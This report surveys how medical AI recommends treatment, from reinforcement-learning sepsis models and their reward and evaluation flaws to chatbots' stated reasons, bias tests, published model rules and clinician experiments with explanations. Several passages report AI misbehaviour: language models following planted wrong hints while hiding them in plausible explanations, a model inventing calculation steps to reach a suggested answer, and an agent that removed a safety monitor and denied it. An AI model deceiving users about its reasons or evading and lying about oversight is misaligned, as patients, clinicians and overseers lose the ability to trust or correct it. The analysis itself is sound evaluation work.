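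The reply is convincing about what the goal should be, but a single reward at the end makes it hard for a model to learn which of many doses helped. In 2020, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested this on a related sepsis model that used a neural network (*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*). When they replaced a reward for short-term changes in the predicted risk of death with rewards for longer-term outcomes, the model recommended high fluid doses more often, and its advice varied more between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A reward closer to what patients care about may therefore produce less dependable advice.

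### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Komorowski and colleagues did not treat anyone according to the policy. They estimated how patients would have done under it by using the records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way, which is known as *off-policy evaluation*. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (chance that the policy gives the treatment the patient received ÷ chance that doctors give it)

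Patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends get large weights, and the others get very small ones. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of all the patients' rewards.

The developers built 500 versions of the model, chose the one with the best result on held-back Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The estimated value was 84.5 for the model's policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Without the discount, those figures would correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. The developers wrote that attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years, so such a large estimated improvement needs close examination. The goal also changed slightly between training and testing. The other hospitals' data didn't show who was alive after 90 days, so the test counted deaths in hospital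 instead.

A larger problem is that such an estimate may depend on very few patients. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would receive the recommended treatment at 13 steps in a row. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in their own, similar sepsis model. Their test data covered 3,855 patients with an average stay of 13 steps, but doctors had treated only 25 of them as the policy advised throughout. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, so they were not typical.

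Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote that critique. For the AI Clinician, they had reduced the problem by treating the policy as if it chose its recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. This kept every patient's weight above zero, but a single mismatch could still make it tiny.

The developers' second piece of evidence was that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. On a graph, deaths rise on both sides of the recommended dose in a U shape. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for their own model, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their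 graph used average doses, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having received the recommended amount.

### Odd recommendations and missing factors

In the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign of a problem with the model or its evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the method had scored the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that this did not undermine their own policy, because their policy recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did.

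That explains the result, and it is fair to say that the AI Clinician's policy was not effectively the no-drug policy. But it also means that the method can rate a policy that would kill people above doctors' care, so a high score for the AI Clinician is weak evidence.

Gottesman and colleagues found that their model tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because there were almost no records of what happens without treatment, the model rated a rarely tried option above treatments that had often failed in the records. In another experiment, the model could choose only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, and it recommended tubes far more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

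The AI Clinician has some protection against this. Its developers ruled out changes of state that appeared fewer than five times in the data. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the policy recommended something doctors seldom did.

A model can also give bad advice when its state leaves out a fact that affected both the doctor's decision and the outcome. If the state doesn't fully reflect how ill patients are, treatment will look harmful, because the sickest people get the most of it. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of their model's state, its average recommended dose rose to 1.6–1.8 times the original for vasopressors and 1.7–3.1 times for fluids, because the model could no longer account for harm from earlier doses. Statistics can't prove that a state includes everything important,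 so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to check it.

Even the way software groups patients into states can change what the model recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, each time from a different random start. The recommendations from the later runs agreed with those from the first only 26% of the time.

Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and showed their model's recommendations for one patient. The patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and the model advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients with one-hour steps, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They also noted that the patient's doctors had barely increased the vasopressor for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual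 circumstances that the data didn't capture. These objections are strong, and the example can't show how the original model would have behaved.

The critics make a better point about the original model's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single step. The record may then show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a model could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and that their first model might have learned some incorrect decisions. They described it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

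Knowing the reward doesn't help a doctor tell such an error from a real discovery. If the policy recommends a vasopressor at normal blood pressure, the reason may be that early low doses save lives, or the four-hour averages may have produced an error. To judge which is more likely, the doctor needs to know about the factors.

The developers trained a second model, a random forest, to predict when the policy would give each drug, and ranked the patient facts by their importance to that prediction. The ranking looked medically sensible. Jeter and colleagues objected that it did not explain any individual dose, and Komorowski and colleagues accepted this. The policy itself is a table of 750 states with one recommended action for each, so a doctor could look up her patient's state. But each state is a group of patients who were similar across 48 measurements, and the table does not show which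 measurements mattered. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a later study in which doctors saw the AI Clinician's advice together with explanations.

### A narrower model with a more complicated reward

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes OVISS, a model that handles a simpler decision. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure that fluids don't correct. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second, vasopressin. Each hour, OVISS recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

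The model learned from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Its factors were basic facts, such as age and other illnesses, and 14 hourly items. The hourly items included blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate (which tends to rise in shock) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24.

The main article names the parts of the reward but leaves their weights to a supplement. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by an intensive-care website, lists them:

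| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure returns to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

These intermediate rewards give the model much more to learn from than the AI Clinician had, but a patient who dies can score as high as one who survives, or higher. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24 points for survival, and so does one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24. By the same arithmetic, a patient who died after 100 hours would score 80. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, also warn that many small rewards could outweigh the penalty for death, and suggest repeating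 the analysis with a penalty too large for this to happen.

No doctor would endorse this reward as a statement of what she wants for her patients, though there is no sign that the model learned to prolong dying, and its only choice is when to start one drug. A clinician who read only that the model aimed to improve "short-term and hospital outcomes" would not discover the problem with the reward. The Bottom Line also complains that the weights seem arbitrary and don't reflect patients' preferences. The reward could not have included survivors' long-term mental and physical functioning, because the data didn't contain it.

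Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the model on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the model's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

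This test is more careful than the AI Clinician's, but its result depends on the reward. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave each part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps. Equal weights make death count for even less, so the equal-weight check doesn't show what would happen if death counted for more.

Missing factors could also explain the result. The model had no information on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues add that it lacked data on antibiotics. According to Kalimouttou and colleagues, an unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if it raised both the chance of following the model's advice and the risk of death by a little over 45%. They also suggest that patients who got vasopressin early may have had more attentive doctors. Murray and colleagues cite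 randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that found about 5% fewer deaths, a difference that could be due to chance.

To explain the model, the researchers used SHAP, which divides an output among its inputs. The most important factors were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. Like the AI Clinician's ranking, this list doesn't explain any single recommendation. It also doesn't show that the reward can favour a late death over an early recovery.

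### Trials of the treatments, but not of the models

No prospective test of either model seems to have reported results by late 2026. Kalimouttou and colleagues state that OVISS used existing data and that bedside use would require randomised trials, although *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, calls it a prospective validation study. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also relied on past records to build and test a model for steroid treatment, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*.

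Researchers have designed randomised trials of the treatment strategies that the two models favour. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes a trial that compares less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute with waiting until it reaches 0.4. That trial's main outcome is death within 28 days.

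If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the general direction of OVISS's advice. It would not show that doctors need the model, because they could follow the threshold, which has one factor and a goal that anyone can read. To justify the model, a trial would have to show that patients do better if the model times vasopressin for each of them than if doctors use the best simple rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the model did better than three simple rules on past data. Murray and colleagues object that those rules started vasopressin later than current evidence supports, for example at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, and propose 0.25 as a fairer comparison.

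## Language models that give reasons for their medical advice

Chatbots such as ChatGPT seem to explain individual recommendations, which the SHAP ranking for OVISS did not do. A patient who wonders why a chatbot suggested a blood test can ask it and get an answer in plain words.

These chatbots run on *large language models*, networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), the most widespread medical use of these models may be patients informally asking them for advice. These patients often have nobody to check the answer or the reasons given for it.

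### Why the reasons are only more text

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The network calculates a probability for everything it could write next, the software picks one, and the network runs again on the longer text. The model produces both its advice and its reasons this way.

When a language model gives a reason for its medical advice, nothing guarantees that the reason describes the calculation behind the advice. Suppose a 34-year-old woman writes that she has a headache and has just lost her job, and the model advises rest and painkillers. When she asks why, it replies that the headache came on slowly and she has no fever or stiff neck. This is a good medical reason, and the training text contains many like it, so the model could have given it even if the lost job had changed its advice from a scan to rest.

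Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the network takes it in as part of its input. But it doesn't have to, since the question alone may already make one answer likely, and the network may then produce steps that lead to it.

Like the heat maps added to image classifiers, a stated reason can be plausible without being faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that correct answers, consistent answers, and agreement between models are misleadingly reassuring. A model that always ignored blood pressure would be consistent, for example, and several models trained on similar text could share the same shortcut.

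### Changing one fact at a time

The standard test is to change one fact in a case, run the model again, and compare both the advice and the stated reasons. There are four possible results:

| | Reasons mention the changed fact | Reasons don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice changes | The reasons may be faithful | The reasons left out a factor that mattered |
| Advice stays the same | The fact may have been cited only for show | The fact was irrelevant, or the model overlooked it |

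This experiment applies Zerilli's predictive condition. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, but one comparison isn't enough because the software usually picks words partly at random, so the advice might have changed anyway.

Afolabi and colleagues used a planted hint as the changed fact. They gave three commercial models 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then asked the questions again with an added line stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

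| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | About half |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Leaving the hint out of an explanation is more worrying than following it, which isn't very surprising for models trained to follow instructions. A doctor who read ChatGPT's explanation would usually have found a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign that one line in the question had led the model to choose it. In practice, that line might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. Claude's explanations were more open about the hint, but Claude followed it about as often as the other models did.

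Another misleading cue had little effect on the models. When the correct answer to every example question was option B, they hardly favoured B on the next question. A model's response to one misleading cue therefore does not reliably predict its response to another.

In a further experiment, the models had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. The researchers blacked out the quoted words one step at a time, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so the steps may influence the answers more than this figure suggests. Afolabi and colleagues call it a lower bound. They also write that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they are comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. Because the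 models had got many more questions right than wrong, average accuracy fell by one to five points.

Patients may not recognize a poor answer when they read it. The same team had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT replies that doctors considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were small and the laypeople were mostly young.

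### When the written reasoning misses a medical fact

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical content of questions from four collections and tested 14 models. They changed "mild" to "severe" or "acute" to "chronic", reversed a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, an average of 72.9% of the edits neither appeared in the written reasoning nor changed the answer.

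In one example, the researchers took a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and changed "acute" to "chronic". The model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote that the condition was "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about the acute condition instead, and recommended the same drug as before.

Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the 72.9% is not an error rate. The models were often right to keep their answers, and some may have left out the new fact because it didn't matter. A low figure isn't necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and often changed its answers, so its low figure may largely reflect how erratic it was.

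Two other results from the study suggest that the models' answers often didn't depend on their written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers corrupted the reasoning and had the model continue from there, or when they asked for an answer without reasoning. The first result has another possible explanation, because the models could still see the question and may have solved it afresh. Most of the 14 models were also small, and the reasoning of the three commercial ones was hidden, so the study provides little evidence about the written reasoning of the strongest models in late 2026.

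*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates faithfulness from the related ability to name a realistic change in the case that would make a different answer more appropriate. If a chatbot tells a patient to stay at home, she can ask what added symptom would make it send her to hospital. She can then start a new conversation, include that symptom and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, she has a reason to distrust the explanation.

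### Advice that depends on the patient's social group

The care-management algorithm did not use race as a factor. A language model takes in whatever the notes contain, so race, income or housing can affect its advice directly.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues on nine language models. They wrote each of 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions, which differed in the patient's social group but not in the medical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high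 incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

The experiment shows that social group was a factor in the models' advice. As with the care-management scores, a doctor could not have discovered this from one patient. Researchers would have to compare the results with the models' explanations to find out how often the explanations mentioned social group.

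Models can also differ in their biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes tests of three popular Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Their outputs varied with the patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less often with education. Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

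Some changes in advice are justified, because age and sex affect the risk of many diseases. Xu and colleagues accept that a changed answer may reflect either bias or reasonable medicine, so clinicians have to judge which one it reflects. A hospital has a much stronger reason to suspect bias if it finds that the advice differs in urgency between patients who are identical except for a factor such as income.

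### Ratings and rubrics as a reward

These tests concern a language model's factors. Its goal is harder to state than the AI Clinician's because it comes from several stages of training and then from whoever deploys the model.

The initial target is the next word in a text, which has no medical aim at all. A model trained only on this will continue a quack's advertisement as readily as a textbook. Developers then use human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that

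chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer a reassuring answer to a blunt one 73% of the time, the reassuring answer's score should be about one point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The score measures what raters like, which may differ from what helps patients, much as cost differed from illness. Raters also can't see which factors determined an answer, so they may prefer a convincing explanation whether or not it is faithful.

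A *rubric* makes the aim more explicit by listing what a good answer should contain. In 2025, OpenAI published a set of medical rubrics called HealthBench. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For the project, 262 doctors from 26 specialties helped to define the criteria, wrote rubrics and compared the automatic grading with human judgement, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and following instructions. A grader based on the language model GPT-4.1 awards up to 10 points for each criterion and deducts points for harmful advice, according to TechRound.

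The points in a rubric reflect the value judgements of the people who wrote it. Suppose a man asks about tightness in his chest, and the rubric gives 8 points for telling him to get emergency help, 5 for asking about his other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A plainly written answer that sends him to hospital scores 10 out of 15, and an equally plain one that asks about his other symptoms first scores 7. If the doctors who wrote the rubric had swapped the 8 and the 5, the second answer would have scored higher, and they would in effect have chosen a higher threshold for sending people to hospital.

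OpenAI presented HealthBench as a test, and a good score doesn't show what reward a model was trained on. But developers can use similar rubrics as a reward, and a public rubric at least lets doctors argue about the points it awards. In 2025, answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or exceeded those of physicians in all five areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat replies, so the comparison may have favoured the models. A grader also can't tell from a single reply whether its stated reasons are faithful.

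### Published rules of behaviour

Some developers publish a description of how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI reorganised it on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

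In theory, this is close to what McDougall wanted from Watson. If Alice told such a model that she hoped to live until her granddaughter's birth, its advice should start from that aim. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out consequences Alice may have overlooked and leave the decision to her.

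The values can conflict, for example when a patient wants to stop a treatment that keeps him alive. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. A doctor who reads the Spec will learn which considerations OpenAI wants its models to weigh, but often not how much weight each should get.

Chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations and stored memories, so their medical advice may depend on something the patient has forgotten mentioning, such as depression. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should answer questions about its use of such context fully and correctly. The article suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalised an answer, but the reply would be another output and might not reveal what affected the advice. A better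 test would be to ask the medical question again with the memory switched off and see whether the advice changes.

### Instructions the patient doesn't see

A company that builds a health chatbot on someone else's model usually adds its own instructions before the conversation, in a *system message* or *developer message*. Many of these instructions are harmless. A hospital might tell the chatbot to give the local emergency number and never to change a dose. But an insurer could tell it to recommend physiotherapy before mentioning scans, much like the insurer-tuned system in the back-pain example.

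OpenAI's rules rank instructions by who gives them. The first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), ranked the developer's message above the user's when the two conflicted. Mowshowitz considers the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version. OpenAI's hard limits rank above both developer and user messages.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's promise never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says the company aims to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The promise about system messages doesn't cover a chatbot that an insurer or clinic builds on the same model. OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so a patient who has read it would still need to see an insurer's instructions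 to know what the insurer asked the chatbot to do.

### Why a stated goal may not be the learned one

OpenAI says that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind new rules, teach something unintended, or fail to cover an unusual situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

Chest X-ray models learned to rely on lettering on the film, and a medical chatbot might learn a similar shortcut. If raters and rubrics reward advice to see a doctor in most training conversations, the model may learn to add it everywhere, including for a patient writing from a hospital bed. It would score well in training, even though the developers' stated aim of appropriate care was sincere.

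Asking the model about its goal isn't enough to establish what the goal is. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible with a few examples, and it reports that compliance has improved from one model to the next. The reported improvement supports the claim that training is moving models towards the stated goal. For a medical product, the tests would also need to include medical cases and the deployer's own instructions.

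### Measuring values from clinical choices

Researchers can also work out what values a model's choices imply. In *Medical artificial intelligence and human values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue that human values enter medical models at every stage, from the choice of training data to the way people use them. In one of their examples, GPT-4's recommendation on growth hormone for a short child depended on whether the prompt gave it the role of the child's doctor or of an insurer's representative, even though the medical facts were the same.

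The two chemotherapy options from the Watson example show how a choice can reveal a value. Strong chemotherapy gives 30 months of life, 12 of them with severe side effects. The milder treatment has 2 such months, and a researcher raises its total survival month by month, starting from 20. Suppose the model switches to the milder treatment at 27 months. At that point the two scores are equal:

30 − 12d = 27 − 2d, so d = 0.3

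The model behaves as if a patient would give up 0.3 months of life to avoid a month of severe side effects. This value, d, is close to the first patient's 0.2 and far from the second patient's 0.9. If the researcher adds an insurer's instructions and the switch comes at 22 months, d has risen to 0.8, so the instructions have changed the model's goal. If the switch point changes each time she rewords the question, the model has no stable value of d.

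*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also measures models' values from their clinical decisions. This avoids relying on a model's description of its own values, which might be no more faithful than its other explanations.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares several models with people in dilemmas about which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. The models prioritised patients' characteristics very differently from people. They also nearly always picked a patient, even when they could choose to flip a coin, whereas people were sometimes undecided. Further training on a few examples often made the models more consistent and better at expressing indecision. The models' decisiveness matters for consent, because a patient who gets a firm recommendation may not realise that reasonable people would be undecided.

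It is less clear what a model should match. Matching the average person would poorly serve a patient with unusual wishes, and doctors split almost evenly on the feeding-tube case used to illustrate the Values In the Model label. Models may also disagree with one another. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, audited how advice on ethics cases varies from model to model. Where the advice does vary, a hospital that chooses a model for its price is also choosing among values, probably without meaning to.

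### Tracing an answer inside the model

All these experiments change a model's input and observe its output. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes its method as a black-box test that doesn't trace the model's mechanism, and Afolabi and colleagues leave the study of internal activity to future work on models with public weights.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can sometimes trace part of how it produced a medical answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to translate the model's activity into *features*, each of which responds to a recognisable idea, and then followed how the features affected one another.

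One of their cases was a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain below her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. When asked for one more symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances. The trace showed that the details of the case had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never named, and that these features had led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead. If the model had told a doctor that it suspected pre-eclampsia, these results would have given the doctor good evidence that this reason was faithful.

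The same work found an unfaithful explanation in a mathematics problem. After a user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to it, then presented them as an ordinary calculation. Something similar may have happened with the planted hints in the MedQA questions, but nobody can tell from the explanations alone.

A trace of this kind can show that a particular idea influenced a particular answer, but it doesn't provide a complete list of factors. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features also belong to an approximation of the model, so the suppression experiment was an important check, as swapping the markers was in the X-ray audit. A hospital that rents a commercial model can't repeat this work without the weights, but it can change one fact in a patient's case and ask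 the model again.

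## Experiments that showed clinicians and patients an AI's reasons

Changing one fact in a case and asking the model again can show whether the model's stated reasons are true, but not whether true reasons would help a doctor. A doctor who sees the factors behind the advice might follow good advice more often and overrule advice based on the wrong facts. Or she might skim the reasons, find that they sound medical, and do whatever the model recommends. To find out which happens, researchers have given people AI advice with and without reasons, and made some of the advice wrong.

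### Over-reliance and well-calibrated trust

*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means ignoring it when it is right. *Well-calibrated* trust avoids both. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor who doesn't trust a tool may still rely on it because she has no time to work without it. So a questionnaire about trust can't reveal over-reliance.

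Overall accuracy can't reveal it either. Suppose, with invented figures, that people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, so that anyone who overrules wrong advice gets the right answer:

| Explanation | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct answers if the AI is right 80 times | Correct answers if the AI is right 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 68 | 65 |
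| Persuasive | 90% | 60% | 80 | 65 |
| Informative | 80% | 10% | 82 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation only makes people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. With the better AI, it therefore looks almost as good as the informative explanation, but the benefit vanishes if the AI gets worse, as the chest X-ray models did on images from elsewhere. A useful experiment has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately.

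### Biased advice with revealing heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind on hospital clinicians. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was to be the cause.

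Each clinician was to judge two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives their approximate accuracy with AI, and the change from 73.0% in percentage points:

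| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost. Even that gain may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. With a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians would still have done about four points worse than with no AI.

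The heat maps openly highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An explanation can therefore highlight the wrong factor without the reader noticing a problem, probably because a coloured patch over a bone doesn't show that the model may be picking up the patient's age. DeGrave's team drew conclusions like that only after editing X-rays and running the model again.

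Jabbour and colleagues note that regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's errors. Their results are good evidence against relying on heat maps for this, but don't rule out plainer explanations. A clinician might have found it easier to reject a prediction with the line "raised because the patient is over 80" beneath it.

### Where intensive-care doctors look

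The AI Clinician's developers tested a list of factors instead of a heat map. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a simple ranking of the factors behind them.

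The AI's recommended doses influenced what doctors prescribed, but showing the factors behind them had no measurable additional effect. The advice moved fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the factors and 85 with them. For vasopressor, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Seeing other doctors' doses had a somewhat smaller effect, which could have been chance.

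Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment measured influence on the doctors' prescriptions, not whether they prescribed better. The reasons may have added nothing because the recommendation alone had already led the doctors to change their prescriptions as much as they were willing to. Some doctors also said the listed factors made no physiological sense. If a model uses patterns doctors can't see, its explanations will tend to seem implausible to them, which is a problem for anyone designing such explanations.

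The doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than those who didn't.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded what doctors looked at. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. They examined the patient and chose doses, then saw a made-up AI recommendation on a screen and could revise their doses. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe. The screen also showed four explanations at once, including a ranking of factors and examples from the training data.

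The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in a study of 19 people. The doctors evidently noticed the strange doses, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to work out what was wrong. They still rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings didn't match how much they had looked at each one.

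In another simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. Doctors whose first choice was far from their colleagues' average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't easily use prescribing habits to identify the doctors most likely to accept it.

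*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a small test that also found little benefit. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with an AI's dose, and with the dose and an explanation. Any improvement, measured against an expert panel's doses, was slight and not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, though, the test could easily have missed a useful effect.

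### More trust, and slightly more accuracy

The most encouraging results for explanations come from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. According to the summary in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, the explanations increased 116 clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

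Neither of these is a gain in accuracy. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in final diagnostic performance between kinds of explanation, and it cites Chanda's work as finding the same. More trust is still useful if doctors would otherwise ignore a good model, which was Hatherley's argument for readable models. But an explanation that raises trust in the model's wrong diagnoses as much as in its right ones encourages over-reliance, and an average trust score would not distinguish this from a useful increase in trust.

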